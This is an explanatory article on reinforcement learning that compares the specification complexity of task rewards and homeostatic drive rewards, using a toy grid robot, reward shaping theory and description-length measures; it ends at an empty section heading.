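# Comparing the specification complexity of task rewards and homeostatic drive systems

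## What a task reward and a homeostatic reward each ask a designer to write

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a stream of numbers that grade its behaviour. The program, together with any body it controls, is the agent. At each time step the agent observes the current state (for a robot on a warehouse floor, perhaps just its position) and picks an action. The action leads to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that may be positive, negative or zero. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Learning consists in adjusting the policy until it brings in as much reward as possible over time, where "over time" has an exact meaning. The agent maximises the expected value of

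r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

in which the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. It makes late rewards count for less than early ones. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives five steps from now is worth about 5.9 today; with γ = 0.99 it is worth about 9.5.

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that in standard reinforcement learning theory, the designer decides on the reward beforehand. Most designers write a task reward, a function that specifies the outcomes they want in the outside world by adding points for reaching a goal, for example, and subtracting them for breaking something. A homeostatic reward is modelled on homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps its temperature, blood sugar and similar variables within narrow bounds. The designer picks some variables inside the agent and gives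 each a setpoint, the value at which the agent should hold it. The agent gains reward when its internal state moves towards the setpoints and loses reward when it moves away.

A homeostatic reward often looks shorter than a task reward when written out. Some researchers think the agent's body replaces part of the designer's work, while others suspect that the work is still there but not visible in the written reward.

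### The homeostatic model, step by step

Most later work on homeostatic rewards builds on a neuroscience model that Keramati and Gutkin presented in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). They wanted to explain how an animal's needs shape what it learns, so they wrote a formula for the psychologist Clark Hull's old idea that an outcome is rewarding because it relieves a bodily need.

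The animal's internal state at time t is a list of N numbers, H_t = (h₁,t, …, h_N,t), one for each variable that the body regulates, such as glucose level or core temperature. The setpoint is a list of the same length, H* = (h*₁, …, h*_N). The drive is one number that measures how far the whole internal state lies from the setpoint:

D(H_t) = ( Σᵢ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ,t|ⁿ )^(1/m)

In words: take each variable's deviation, drop the sign, raise it to the power n, add up the results and take the m-th root of the total. The drive is zero when every variable sits at its setpoint, and it grows whether a variable is too low or too high. An action then brings an outcome K_t, a list of the amounts by which it shifts each internal variable, so that H_{t+1} = H_t + K_t. The reward is the fall in drive:

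r = D(H_t) − D(H_{t+1})

Suppose an animal has two regulated variables, energy and water, with both setpoints at 10 and both exponents equal to 2. Energy is now at 7 and water at 6, so the deviations are 3 and 4 and the drive is √(9 + 16) = 5. A meal that adds 3 units of energy removes the energy deviation and lowers the drive to √16 = 4, for a reward of 5 − 4 = 1. A meal that adds 9 units would instead raise energy to 16, six units past its setpoint. The drive would rise to √(36 + 16), about 7.2, and the reward would be about −2.2. Food has no fixed value in this model, so the designer doesn't have to specify one.

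With m = n = 2, the drive is the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance. Keramati and Gutkin mistakenly give that name to m = n = 1, where the formula adds up the raw deviations and gives 7 in the example instead of 5. The two versions agree only when there is a single variable. The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues, including Gutkin, has the correct values but reverses the letters, with m inside the sum and n in the root, so anyone who carries exponents from one paper to the other has to swap them. The formulas here keep the 2014 arrangement, as do Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*.

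Keramati and Gutkin require the exponents to satisfy n > m > 1, because the model then reproduces several findings from animal experiments: larger portions are more rewarding, food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, a strong unrelated need lowers the value of food, and animals prefer a certain portion to a gamble with the same average. With a single variable, n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the deviation. One unit of food is then worth 9 − 4 = 5 to an animal that is three units short, and 1 − 0 = 1 to an animal that is one unit short. With m = n = 2, the same unit is worth 1 to both, so hunger no longer affects the reward. The exponents also determine whether unrelated needs affect the reward. In the two-variable example, the meal gave a reward of 1 while the animal was thirsty, and would have given 3 if the water level had been right; with m = n = 1, it gives 3 in either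 case.

Keramati and Gutkin also prove that, as long as γ is below 1, a policy that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards is the same policy that minimises the discounted sum of the drives. The proof takes one line of algebra. Each reward is a difference between neighbouring drives, so most terms cancel, and over an unending run what remains is

Σ γᵗr_t = D(H₀) − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗD(H_{t+1})

The agent cannot change its starting drive D(H₀), so it can only get more reward by keeping later drives small. Without discounting, the factor (1 − γ) would be zero, and an agent could wander far from its setpoints and come back without losing any reward. A reviewer, in a report the journal published, objected that the proof rests on how Keramati and Gutkin define drive, and the two responded by adding "Within this framework" to their abstract. The objection is fair as a remark about biology. The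 theorem is still useful to a designer because it shows that the reward amounts to an instruction to keep deviations small, and sooner rather than later.

### The claim that the body takes over the complexity

Keramati and Gutkin wrote about animals, but the dispute over specification begins with engineers who gave the same kind of reward to artificial agents. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) trained simulated agents to control their own movements using only a reward computed from the state of the agent's body. They write that because the reward comes from the body, its complexity is "outsourced" to the interaction between the body's state and its surroundings. They say the definition stays simple, while the learned behaviour can be surprisingly complex.

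The designer of a homeostatic reward specifies energy and an energy setpoint, but not food, its location or the movements that lead to it. These matter to the agent only because its body loses energy over time and the world lets it regain energy in some places and not in others. *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes how the demands of the body's internal dynamics, coupled with the external environment, organise what the agent does. The 2025 review describes simulated agents that learned to move their whole body as a side effect of controlling their internal states, so no one had to write a reward for walking.

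Saying that complexity is "outsourced" from the reward implies that someone still has to do that work elsewhere, with some effort. Yoshida and colleagues (2021) list their contributions as an extension to continuous motor control, a comparison of homeostatic reward formulas and a demonstration of the behaviour that emerged. They do not list a measurement of how much complexity left the reward or where it went.

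The designer of a homeostatic reward still has to choose the variables, the setpoints and the sensors. Before choosing a setpoint, the designer needs a variable, which means deciding how finely to describe the body. Laurencon and colleagues give the example of food, which a model can represent coarsely, as the quantity of food in the body, or finely, as the concentration of glucose. They state that this level of abstraction is a parameter the modeller sets.

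Setpoints are more contested. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) argue that homeostatic parameters "are not arbitrarily defined" but are fundamental to whether the agent stays viable and can function. This is a good argument for an animal or a physical machine, since a robot's motors stop below a certain battery level whatever the designer prefers. It is weaker for a simulated body, because a person also sets the conditions for viability, and different values would make a different body with a different problem to solve. In one of Yoshida and Man's environments, a row of five positions with food at one end, the energy setpoint is 0, each time step uses 0.003 units of energy, and a piece of food restores 0.1. The episode (one training run, from start to reset) ends if an agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1, so an agent that starts at the setpoint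 and never eats lasts about 333 steps. Yoshida and Man also multiply the fall in drive by 100 before passing it to the learning algorithm.

In a more telling case from the same study, Yoshida and Man tested when an agent with access to food would share it with a partner who had none. Agents that regulated only their own energy did not learn to share, even when they could observe the partner's energy level. Sharing appeared once Yoshida and Man added the partner's drive, multiplied by 0.5, to the agent's own. This is a legitimate finding about what sharing requires, but it also shows designers getting an outcome they wanted in the outside world by changing the agent's internal variables. *Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots*, a 2025 preprint on a simulated lizard-like agent, gives a milder example. Its basic agent balances temperature, energy, hydration, security and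 mating, and its designers then built a "cautious" version in which they chose to rank security above the other needs.

An agent can respond only to the bodily states its sensors detect. An animal has to estimate how a food will affect its body before digesting it, and Keramati and Gutkin suppose that it does so by taste and smell. Their theorem holds only if the estimate is unbiased. Saccharin tastes as if it will relieve hunger but does not, so an animal may keep seeking it out to no benefit. Similarly, a robot whose thermometer reads five degrees low would behave incorrectly even with a correct reward formula.

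The reviewers also objected to the shape of the drive. In the published reviews, they called m, n and the discount factor "arbitrary parameters" and warned that ad hoc additions undermine the claim that the model shows what is optimal. Keramati and Gutkin partly answer this by remarking that m, n and H* can be regarded as "free parameters of an evolutionary process". On this view, evolution eventually settles the species into an equilibrium density, a stable probability distribution over its members' internal states. Members are usually in states near the setpoint and rarely in states far from it, and the drive of a state corresponds to its improbability. So an animal's setpoint came from many generations of selection rather than from a designer.

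This remark gives a little support to both sides. It explains how a creature can have a rich set of rewards without a designer, which makes "outsourced" an attractive description. But it also implies that the values came from somewhere, through a long process, and a robot has no such history unless someone runs an artificial one. The reply can also be taken too far. The fact that someone chose the setpoints doesn't show that choosing them took as much work as writing a task reward would have, or that all the work of adding a battery should count toward the reward when the robot needed a battery anyway. The strongest form of the reply, the conservation claim, is that a body and setpoints only move the work of specification elsewhere and never reduce the total, and the fact that somebody typed in a setpoint is not enough to establish this.

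### Two robots on one floor

The two kinds of reward can be compared using a toy example, in which a robot moves one cell up, down, left or right per step on a 16 × 16 grid. One cell holds a charging dock, and a rectangular block of cells forms a hot zone. The designer wants the robot to reach the dock and stay out of the hot zone. Real machines face similar situations. *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, a research news item from AlphaGalileo, mentions a planetary rover that may break off an operation because of its battery or its temperature.

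The task robot's reward is defined in terms of these outcomes. The robot receives +10 when it reaches the dock, which ends the episode, −5 for every hot cell it enters, and −0.1 for every step it takes. Without discounting, a 20-step route around the hot zone earns 10 − 2 = 8, while a 14-step route through three hot cells earns 10 − 1.4 − 15 = −6.4. Entering one hot cell reduces the total by as much as 50 extra steps, so on a floor of this size the best policy avoids the hot zone whenever there is a way around it.

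The homeostatic robot has two internal variables, charge (c) and temperature (T). Its drive is the 2014 formula with a weight added to each variable:

D = ( w_c |c* − c|ⁿ + w_T |T* − T|ⁿ )^(1/m)

and its reward is again the fall in D from one step to the next. The designer supplies the setpoints c* and T*, the weights w_c and w_T, and the exponents n and m.

Keramati and Gutkin use no weights. Laurencon and colleagues report that Konidaris and Barto had earlier multiplied each drive by a coefficient that expressed its current priority. Laurencon and colleagues preferred not to use weights, partly because theoretical results are then easier to obtain. Weights are convenient for the toy robot because its designer has to decide how many per cent of charge are as bad as one degree of heat. Without weights, the designer would still make that decision implicitly through the choice of units, since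 measuring temperature in tenths of a degree makes every temperature deviation ten times as large.

The body's charge falls a little with every step and rises at the dock. Its temperature rises in the hot zone and drifts back to its resting level elsewhere. These dynamics go slightly beyond the 2014 model. Laurencon and colleagues point out that in that model the internal state doesn't change when the agent does nothing, so an agent could reach its setpoint once and stay there forever.

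| | Task robot | Homeostatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Written in the reward | the dock's cell, the hot rectangle, and the amounts +10, −5 and −0.1 | charge and temperature, with a setpoint and a weight for each, and the exponents n and m |
| Measured in order to compute the reward | the robot's position | the robot's charge and temperature |
| How the dock and the hot zone affect the reward | the reward function names them | they change charge and temperature |
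| End of the episode | arrival at the dock | no ending in the reward |

The pair is a favorable case for the homeostatic side because a body can register a dock and a hot zone. Keramati and Gutkin limit their theory to rewards that have a regulatory system behind them, and they leave social rewards and the appeal of novelty as an open problem. A designer who wanted the robot to deliver parcels would have to invent an internal variable that a delivered parcel improves, and the homeostatic reward would then start to resemble a task reward.

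Even in the favorable case, the two robots may behave differently. The task robot loses 5 for each hot cell and never gets it back. The homeostatic robot loses reward as it warms up and regains nearly all of it as it cools down. If one step raises the drive by 1 and the next lowers it by 1, the discounted total with γ = 0.99 is −1 + 0.99 = −0.01. Its net loss comes from the time it spends away from its setpoints. With a nearly empty battery, it may therefore do better to cut across a corner of the hot zone, because every step it saves on the way to the dock is one less step at low charge.

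The designer also has to know the robot's resting temperature to choose the temperature setpoint, T*. Drive grows as temperature moves away from T* in either direction, so if T* is above the resting temperature, a robot standing on a cool cell will be too cold and can reduce its drive by warming up in the hot zone.

The two robots differ most clearly when the battery is full. The task robot heads for the dock from any cell, because docking earns +10 whatever its charge. A homeostatic robot that starts with its charge at the setpoint gains nothing from docking until it has used some of that charge.

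## When two reward specifications count as the same

The shortest reward a designer can write is zero everywhere. It has almost no complexity by any measure, but it makes all policies equally good, including one that drives a robot in circles until its battery dies. A comparison of complexity therefore needs a common standard that both specifications must meet. Choosing that standard takes some care, because two rewards can have the same best behaviour but rank all the other behaviours differently.

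*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies how a program can infer a reward function from data such as human demonstrations. Many reward functions usually fit the same data. The paper treats two reward functions as equivalent if a chosen computation, such as finding the best policies, gives the same result for both. Rewards that rank all policies alike also have the same best policies, but rewards with the same best policies can rank the other policies differently, so whether two rewards count as the same depends on what the designer wants from them.

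### Changes that leave the best policies alone

Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every policy's total by that number, so the best policy stays the best. The factor of 100 that Yoshida and Man apply to the fall in drive therefore doesn't change which policy is best. This holds only when the factor multiplies the whole reward. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) also multiplies the fall in drive by 100, but then subtracts a small penalty for tilted posture and motor effort to help training. Doubling the 100 without doubling the penalty would make more effort worthwhile for the same meal, which could change the best policy.

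Adding a constant c to every step's reward, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a constant shift, is safe only if the episode never ends, because every policy then gains the same amount, c/(1 − γ). The task robot's episode ends when it docks. Suppose its designer adds 1 to every step's reward and sets γ = 0.99. An ordinary step now earns 0.9 instead of −0.1, so wandering forever on cool cells is worth 0.9/0.01 = 90. Driving onto the dock from an adjacent cell is worth only 10.9, so the best policy is never to dock.

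A less obvious change comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Designers often add extra rewards as hints to speed up learning, a practice known as shaping, and the hints can backfire. If the task robot earned an extra +1 for each step towards the dock and lost nothing for stepping away, shuttling back and forth forever would be worth about 40 at γ = 0.99, after step costs. Driving ten cells straight to the dock would be worth about 18. Ng and colleagues showed that a designer can avoid such bugs by choosing a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state, and adding

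F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Over a run of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out, the new total G′ is related to the old total G by

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent does not control its starting state s₀, and if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the term for the final state s_T approaches zero as T grows without limit. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount.

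For example, let Φ be minus the number of steps to the dock, with γ = 0.99. From ten cells away, a step closer adds 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09 and a step further away adds −0.89. A robot that steps closer and then returns collects a discounted total of 0.199, as does one that steps away and then returns. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this property to correct the common statement that a loop earns no shaping reward. A loop can earn some, but no policy can gain an advantage by looping.

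Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that a change to the reward must be shaping of this form, up to positive scaling and a constant, if it is to preserve the best policies in every world and for every original reward. A designer who knows the world has more freedom. Skalse and colleagues point out that rewards for impossible transitions can take any value. For example, adding a reward of a million for an impossible jump between opposite corners of the floor would not change the task robot's behavior.

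The length of one particular reward specification is a poor guide to how much specification the task requires. The designer could add a shaping term to the task reward, built from a table of arbitrary potentials for the 256 cells, and make the text many times longer without changing the best policies.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that shaping may change the best policy if episodes can end in states with different potentials, because the term γᵀΦ(s_T) then depends on what the agent did. The usual fix is to set the potential to zero in every state that ends an episode. The paper does not use this fix, giving up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same in exchange for a stronger effect on learning speed.

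### Rewarding a fall in drive and penalising drive

The homeostatic robot earns the fall in drive at each step. Its designer could instead write a plain penalty, equal to minus the drive at the end of each step. The identity behind Keramati and Gutkin's theorem relates the two. In the discounted sum of falls, D₁ appears once as −D₁ and once as +γD₁, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. The same happens to every later drive, so for γ below 1 and a bounded drive

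Σ γᵗ(D_t − D_{t+1}) = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗD_{t+1}

The sum on the right is the total that the plain penalty would subtract. The two rewards therefore differ only by a positive factor and a fixed starting value, so the same policies are optimal under both. With γ = 0.9, an agent whose drive goes 5, 3, 0 and then stays at 0 receives a total reward of 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7 for the falls, and the right-hand side gives 5 − 0.1 × 3 = 4.7. If the drive goes 5, 5, 0 instead, both sides give 4.5. Laurencon and colleagues obtain the same result in continuous time through integration by parts, with −ln γ in place of 1 − γ.

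The result also follows from the two harmless changes above. Multiplying the penalty −D_{t+1} by 1 − γ gives −(1 − γ)D_{t+1}, and shaping with Φ = −D adds D_t − γD_{t+1}. The sum is D_t − D_{t+1}, the homeostatic reward.

Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, goes further and suggests that the homeostatic reward could be pure shaping. On this reading, the outside world supplies no reward, and evolution has given animals a potential that estimates something like expected lifetime from their internal state. Dayan works without discounting. In an unending discounted run, pure shaping would give every policy the same total reward, so an agent would have no reason to prefer one over another. Keramati and Gutkin's reward avoids this because it doesn't discount the drive after the step, which leaves a penalty of (1 − γ)D_{t+1}. At γ = 0.99 this penalty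 is 1% of the drive, and it accounts for the agent's entire preference for staying near its setpoints.

At γ = 1 the leftover penalty disappears, and the reductions in drive over T steps sum to D₀ − D_T, so the total depends only on the first and last states. The plain penalty still depends on the states in between, because an agent that spends longer at high drive accumulates a larger penalty. The discount factor is therefore part of the homeostatic specification, even though it doesn't appear in the reward formula.

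The equivalence can also fail below γ = 1 if an episode can end early. Keramati and Gutkin's proof covers trajectories that finish at the setpoint, where the drive is zero. In the nutrition study by Yoshida and colleagues, however, the simulated animal dies when either of its two nutrients leaves the range from −1 to 1. Suppose an agent has a drive of 4 and can either stay there forever or let its drive rise to 5 and die. With γ = 0.99, the plain penalty gives −400 for living and −5 for dying, so the agent should choose to die. The fall-in-drive reward gives 0 for living and −1 for dying, because death at a drive of 5 scores the same as staying at 5 forever, so the agent should choose to live.

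Even where the best policies match, agents may not learn them equally fast. In their 2021 comparison of homeostatic rewards, Yoshida and colleagues found that the version based on the difference in drive performed best. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain how this is possible. An agent that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potentials added to its estimates of each action's value. Shaping therefore works as an initial guess at those values, and a better guess can greatly shorten training.

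### Translating between rewards and drives

Any homeostatic reward is also an ordinary reward, as long as the state includes the internal variables. In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues describe the full state space as the product of an internal and an external state space. In the nutrition study, the simulated animal receives 27 numbers about its posture and movement, 40 about nearby food and 2 about its nutrients. For the toy robot, the external state is one of 256 cells. Adding charge and temperature at 100 levels each would give 2.56 million states. Without these internal variables, the same move from the same cell could earn different rewards, so no function of position alone could reproduce them.

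The translation in the other direction looks just as easy. If a reward R never exceeds some maximum R_max, define

D = R_max − R

This D is never negative, and it is zero when the reward is at its maximum. In an unending run, minimising the discounted sum of D is the same as maximising the discounted sum of R. The task robot's highest reward is 9.9, for the step onto the dock, so an ordinary step has a drive of 10 and a step into a hot cell has a drive of 15.

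The problem with constant shifts applies to those numbers. Without discounting, the 20-step route around the hot zone totals 19 × 10 = 190, while the 14-step route through three hot cells totals 10 × 10 + 3 × 15 = 145. Minimising the "drive" therefore favours the hot route, although the original reward favoured the cool one by 14.4 points. To repair the translation, the designer has to add 9.9 for every step after docking. Over 20 steps the hot route then totals 204.4, which restores the 14.4-point preference for the cool route. But the robot's drive then stays 9.9 units above satisfaction forever, even after the robot has done everything its designer wanted.

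It is hard to call this quantity a drive in any useful sense. In the 2025 review, a drive must have its minimum at the setpoint and rise with distance from it. A memory register that holds the latest reward, with R_max as its setpoint, meets both requirements. If meeting them were enough, every bounded task reward would be homeostatic and there would be nothing to compare. The translation also doesn't shorten the specification, because the definition of D contains all of R.

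The case for requiring a real regulated variable is that it still affects the robot without the reward. If the designer deletes the reward function, the battery still runs down and the robot still stops, but the number in the register no longer affects anything. Yoshida and Man describe a related property called vulnerability, in which an agent's homeostatic states affect its ability to regulate them, so an agent in poor condition has more trouble maintaining itself. Charge fits this description well, but temperature fits it less well because nothing in the toy example makes a hot robot drive worse.

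In a simulation, a designer can still sometimes make the same change in either the body or the reward. In one version of the nutrition study, Yoshida and colleagues wanted an animal whose intake of one nutrient didn't depend on its need for another. They held one nutrient constant in the simulated body and discarded whatever the animal ate of it. They note that this is mathematically equivalent to ignoring that nutrient's deviation from its setpoint, which a designer could also do by giving the deviation a weight of zero in the drive. Requiring a real variable rules out the register, but it doesn't settle whether to count such a change as part of the body or the reward.

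### Three meanings of "task"

So far, two rewards have counted as the same if they have the same best policies. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, argue that this standard captures too little of a task. They separate what a designer wants from the reward used to convey it, and illustrate the difference with a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. A task defined only as reaching the goal as fast as possible doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. They propose three richer definitions of a task.

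A task can be defined as a set of acceptable policies. In the strict version, a reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies tie for best. A looser version only requires each acceptable policy to score higher than every unacceptable one. Two specifications can count as equal even if they rank the unacceptable policies completely differently. This makes specifications easy to compare, but it also makes it easiest for a short one to qualify.

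A task can also be an ordering of policies into great, good and ones to avoid. The two robots' rewards would then have to rank failures the same way. If the designer thinks it worse to reach the dock overheated than to run out of charge on a cool cell, the homeostatic designer must choose weights on charge and temperature that preserve that ranking as well as get the robot to the dock.

The most detailed option is to rank trajectories, which are individual runs of a fixed length. This ranking can express a request such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least reaching a subgoal within twenty. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that this comes "at the expense of a larger specification". From a single starting cell, there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, sequences of twenty moves to rank. Shaping preserves the order of policies from a given start in an unending run, but it can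 reorder runs that stop after N steps, because the potential of the last state still counts toward the total reward.

For each definition, some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, gives the example of always moving in the same direction on a grid where the state is just the position. Other ways of writing objectives have different limits. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an ordering of policies that such rewards can't induce but formulas in temporal logic can. Internal variables may also help if they carry some information about the past, as a battery level does about how far a robot has driven. This is an advantage of having a body, but a task reward could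 also depend on the battery level.

### The target test

In the comparison of the two robots, a policy is acceptable if it passes a target test. From a random start, the robot must reach the dock before its charge runs out and without exceeding 60 °C, in 95 of 100 runs. Both robots face the same hundred starts and train with the same algorithm for the same number of steps, so that easier starts or extra training aren't mistaken for a better specification. The two rewards don't need to be equivalent under scaling or shaping, as long as each produces a policy that passes the test.

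The wording of the test affects which robot has the easier job. The homeostatic robot measures charge and temperature, and the task robot measures neither. If the test prohibited hot cells, it would favour the task robot, since the homeostatic robot may cut across a corner of the hot zone when its battery is low. The choice of a 60 °C limit is reasonable if the designer cares about the hot zone only because heat damages the robot. However, a lower limit could force the homeostatic designer to find new weights, while the task robot passed as before because it goes around the zone whenever it can.

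With a hundred runs, passing also depends partly on luck. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time in the long run has about a 62% chance of passing, and one that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 6% chance. A designer who wants the robot to pass reliably has to aim for a success rate of about 99%.

The test ignores much of the behaviour that a designer might care about. A homeostatic robot that starts with a full battery can wander before heading to the dock without affecting its result, as long as it arrives in time. The test also ignores how much charge is left on arrival, and whether the five permitted failures end one cell short of the dock or in the middle of the hot zone. It doesn't cover what happens after docking either. The task robot's episode ends there, so its reward doesn't specify what to do next, while the homeostatic robot keeps regulating its charge and temperature and may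 drive off again.

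## Counting by description length

The most direct way to compare two specifications that pass the target test is to write each one out and measure its length in bits. A bit is a single choice between 0 and 1, so a number with 256 (2⁸) possible values takes 8 bits.

The task robot's reward contains three amounts, +10, −5 and −0.1, which take 24 bits together. The dock is one of 256 cells, so naming it takes 8 bits. Two opposite corners specify the hot rectangle and take another 16 bits, for a total of 48. The homeostatic robot's reward contains six numbers (two setpoints, two weights and the exponents n and m), which also take 48 bits at 8 bits each.

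The tie comes from the choice of example and is not evidence for either side. On a 32 × 32 floor each cell would take 10 bits, so the task reward would grow to 54 bits while the homeostatic reward stayed at 48. A third internal variable would add 16 bits to the homeostatic reward, for its setpoint and weight.

The count also leaves out the scale for the numbers. Eight bits can stand for −0.1 only if the designer and the computer use the same scale, such as steps of 0.1 from −12.8 to 12.7. Also missing are the discount factor that both robots need and the rule that ends the task robot's episode. The largest omission is the code for the two formulas, which gives the 48 bits their meaning and can easily take several hundred bits.

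### The shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity is a measure that includes the code. The Kolmogorov complexity of a finite text x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts on a fixed universal computer. A universal computer is one that can imitate any other computer when given the right program. The text can be the source code of a reward function, for example. Conditional Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input, not counting the length of y.

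Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the binary digits of π as an example. A program of fixed size can print as many digits as its user asks for, so the description needs only a few extra bits to state how many, about 29 for the first million digits. Most strings have no such pattern. Of all strings of n bits, at most a fraction 2^(m−n) have a program of m bits or fewer, so at most one 48-bit string in 1,024 has a program of 38 bits or fewer. Settings that a designer picks as round numbers may have a much shorter description, but most settings of either robot's 48 bits do not.

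K(x) depends on the programming language, and the invariance theorem limits by how much. Take two universal languages, A and B. Because A is universal, someone can write an interpreter for B in it, a program that reads B code and carries it out. Let its length be c_AB. Now take the shortest B program for x and put the interpreter in front of it. The result is an A program that outputs x, so

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c_AB

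Swapping the languages gives K_B(x) ≤ K_A(x) + c_BA, so for every x the two complexities differ by at most the larger of the two constants. Grünwald and Vitányi make the same argument with compilers between LISP and Java, and they double each compiler's length to allow for marking where it ends and the translated program begins.

This result is strong for long texts, because a fixed constant matters less as the text grows, but it is much weaker for comparing two short ones. If x is longer than z in language A, the two inequalities guarantee that x is also longer in B only if the gap in A exceeds c_AB + c_BA. An interpreter for a language such as Python is far longer than 48 bits, so the theorem does not establish which robot has the shorter reward.

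### The same two rewards in several languages

The two formulas are short enough to write out. In Python, with letters in place of the numbers already counted, the task reward is

`a*(s==d)-b*(p<=x<=q)*(r<=y<=t)-c`

Here s is the robot's cell, d is the dock, x and y are the robot's column and row, and p, q, r and t are the edges of the hot rectangle. The line has 32 characters, or 256 bits at 8 bits per character. The fall in drive takes two lines:

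`D=lambda c,t:(w*abs(C-c)**n+v*abs(T-t)**n)**(1/m)`

`D(c,t)-D(e,u)`

The first line defines the drive, with setpoints C and T and weights w and v. The second subtracts the drive after the step from the drive before it. The two lines, including the line break, take 63 characters, or 504 bits. Adding the 48 bits for the numbers gives 304 bits for the task reward and 552 for the homeostatic reward.

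The designer of the homeostatic robot could use the plain penalty on drive instead. This penalty uses the drive formula only once, which reduces the total to 344 bits, but it qualifies only if a robot trained on it also passes the target test.

The language could also have built-in commands for the distance to the setpoint. If the character D returns the drive after the step, E returns the drive before it, and both read the setpoints, weights and exponents from the list of numbers, the homeostatic reward shrinks to `E-D`, or 72 bits in all. The task reward still takes 304 bits.

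This language is rigged, but more neutral choices can also change the order. One more neutral language writes formulas using 32 symbols, at 5 bits each. Some symbols are operations such as "add", "compare" and "absolute value", and others stand for sensor readings or entries in the list of numbers. Each operation comes before the things it acts on, so brackets are unnecessary. The task reward takes 25 symbols, the fall in drive 39 and the plain penalty 20.

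| Total bits, including 48 for the numbers | Task reward | Fall in drive | Plain penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 304 | 552 | 344 |
| Python with built-in drive commands | 304 | 72 | 64 |
| 32-symbol formula language | 173 | 243 | 148 |

The task reward is shorter than the plain penalty in ordinary Python but longer in the formula language, although neither language was designed with drives in mind. In Python, the word "abs" takes 24 bits and every pair of brackets adds more, which lengthens the drive. The task reward is longer in the formula language because each of the four comparisons that locate the hot zone adds bits.

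This is consistent with the invariance theorem, because anyone can translate from the rigged language into ordinary Python by pasting in the definition of the drive, which adds several hundred bits at most. The 480 bits that the drive commands save are most of the total for the toy robots, but they would be 0.003% of it if the reward were a neural network with a million 16-bit weights.

### Substitutes that a designer can compute

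No program can compute K(x) for every x, even after we choose a language. If one could, a slightly longer program could search for the first text whose complexity exceeds a million bits and print it. This longer program would still be far shorter than a million bits, but by definition no program that short can print that text. A program that prints x proves that K(x) is at most the program's length, but no general procedure can confirm that no shorter program exists.

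One substitute is a fixed reward language, like the 32-symbol one, that the designers agree on before they write any rewards. They then compare the shortest formulas they can find in it. This stops either side from adding a convenient command later, but the initial choice still favours some rewards over others. There is a precise sense in which it does. For a computer to tell where one symbol ends and the next begins, the code lengths l₁, l₂, … must satisfy the Kraft inequality,

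Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1

A one-bit code for "drive" uses half of this budget, so 32 other symbols of equal length would need 6 bits each instead of 5. The plain penalty would fall to 55 bits, and the task reward would rise from 173 to 198. As Grünwald and Vitányi explain, choosing code lengths amounts to choosing probabilities, because an efficient code gives a symbol of probability p about log₂(1/p) bits. Giving "drive" a one-bit code therefore means assuming that half the symbols in future rewards will be "drive".

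Another option is to compress the source code with a program such as gzip and measure the result. This reduces some effects of coding style. A second copy of a repeated formula adds little to the compressed size, and it matters less whether a designer names a variable "temperature" or "t" throughout. Compression works best on long files. Gzip adds a fixed 144 bits of overhead to any file, more than half the size of the task robot's whole formula, so compressing that formula would make it longer.

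Two-part minimum description length suits cases where the specification fits the desired behaviour imperfectly. The designer looks for the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(data | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to write the hypothesis and L(data | H) is the number needed to correct its mistakes. Suppose the designer has written down the right first move for each of the hundred starts in the target test. With four possible moves, the plain list takes 200 bits. A reward is a hypothesis about that list, and correcting one wrong move takes about 9 bits, 7 to identify the start and 2 to give the right move. If the 173-bit task reward makes no mistakes and the 148-bit penalty makes two, the totals are 173 and 166, and the penalty wins. With three mistakes it loses, 175 to 173. Both rewards only narrowly beat the plain list, but with a thousand starts the list would take 2,000 bits.

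The two-part method adds to the description length for every mistake, whereas the target test allows a few failures. It still requires choosing a language in which to write H.

### Simplicity does not separate the reward from the planner

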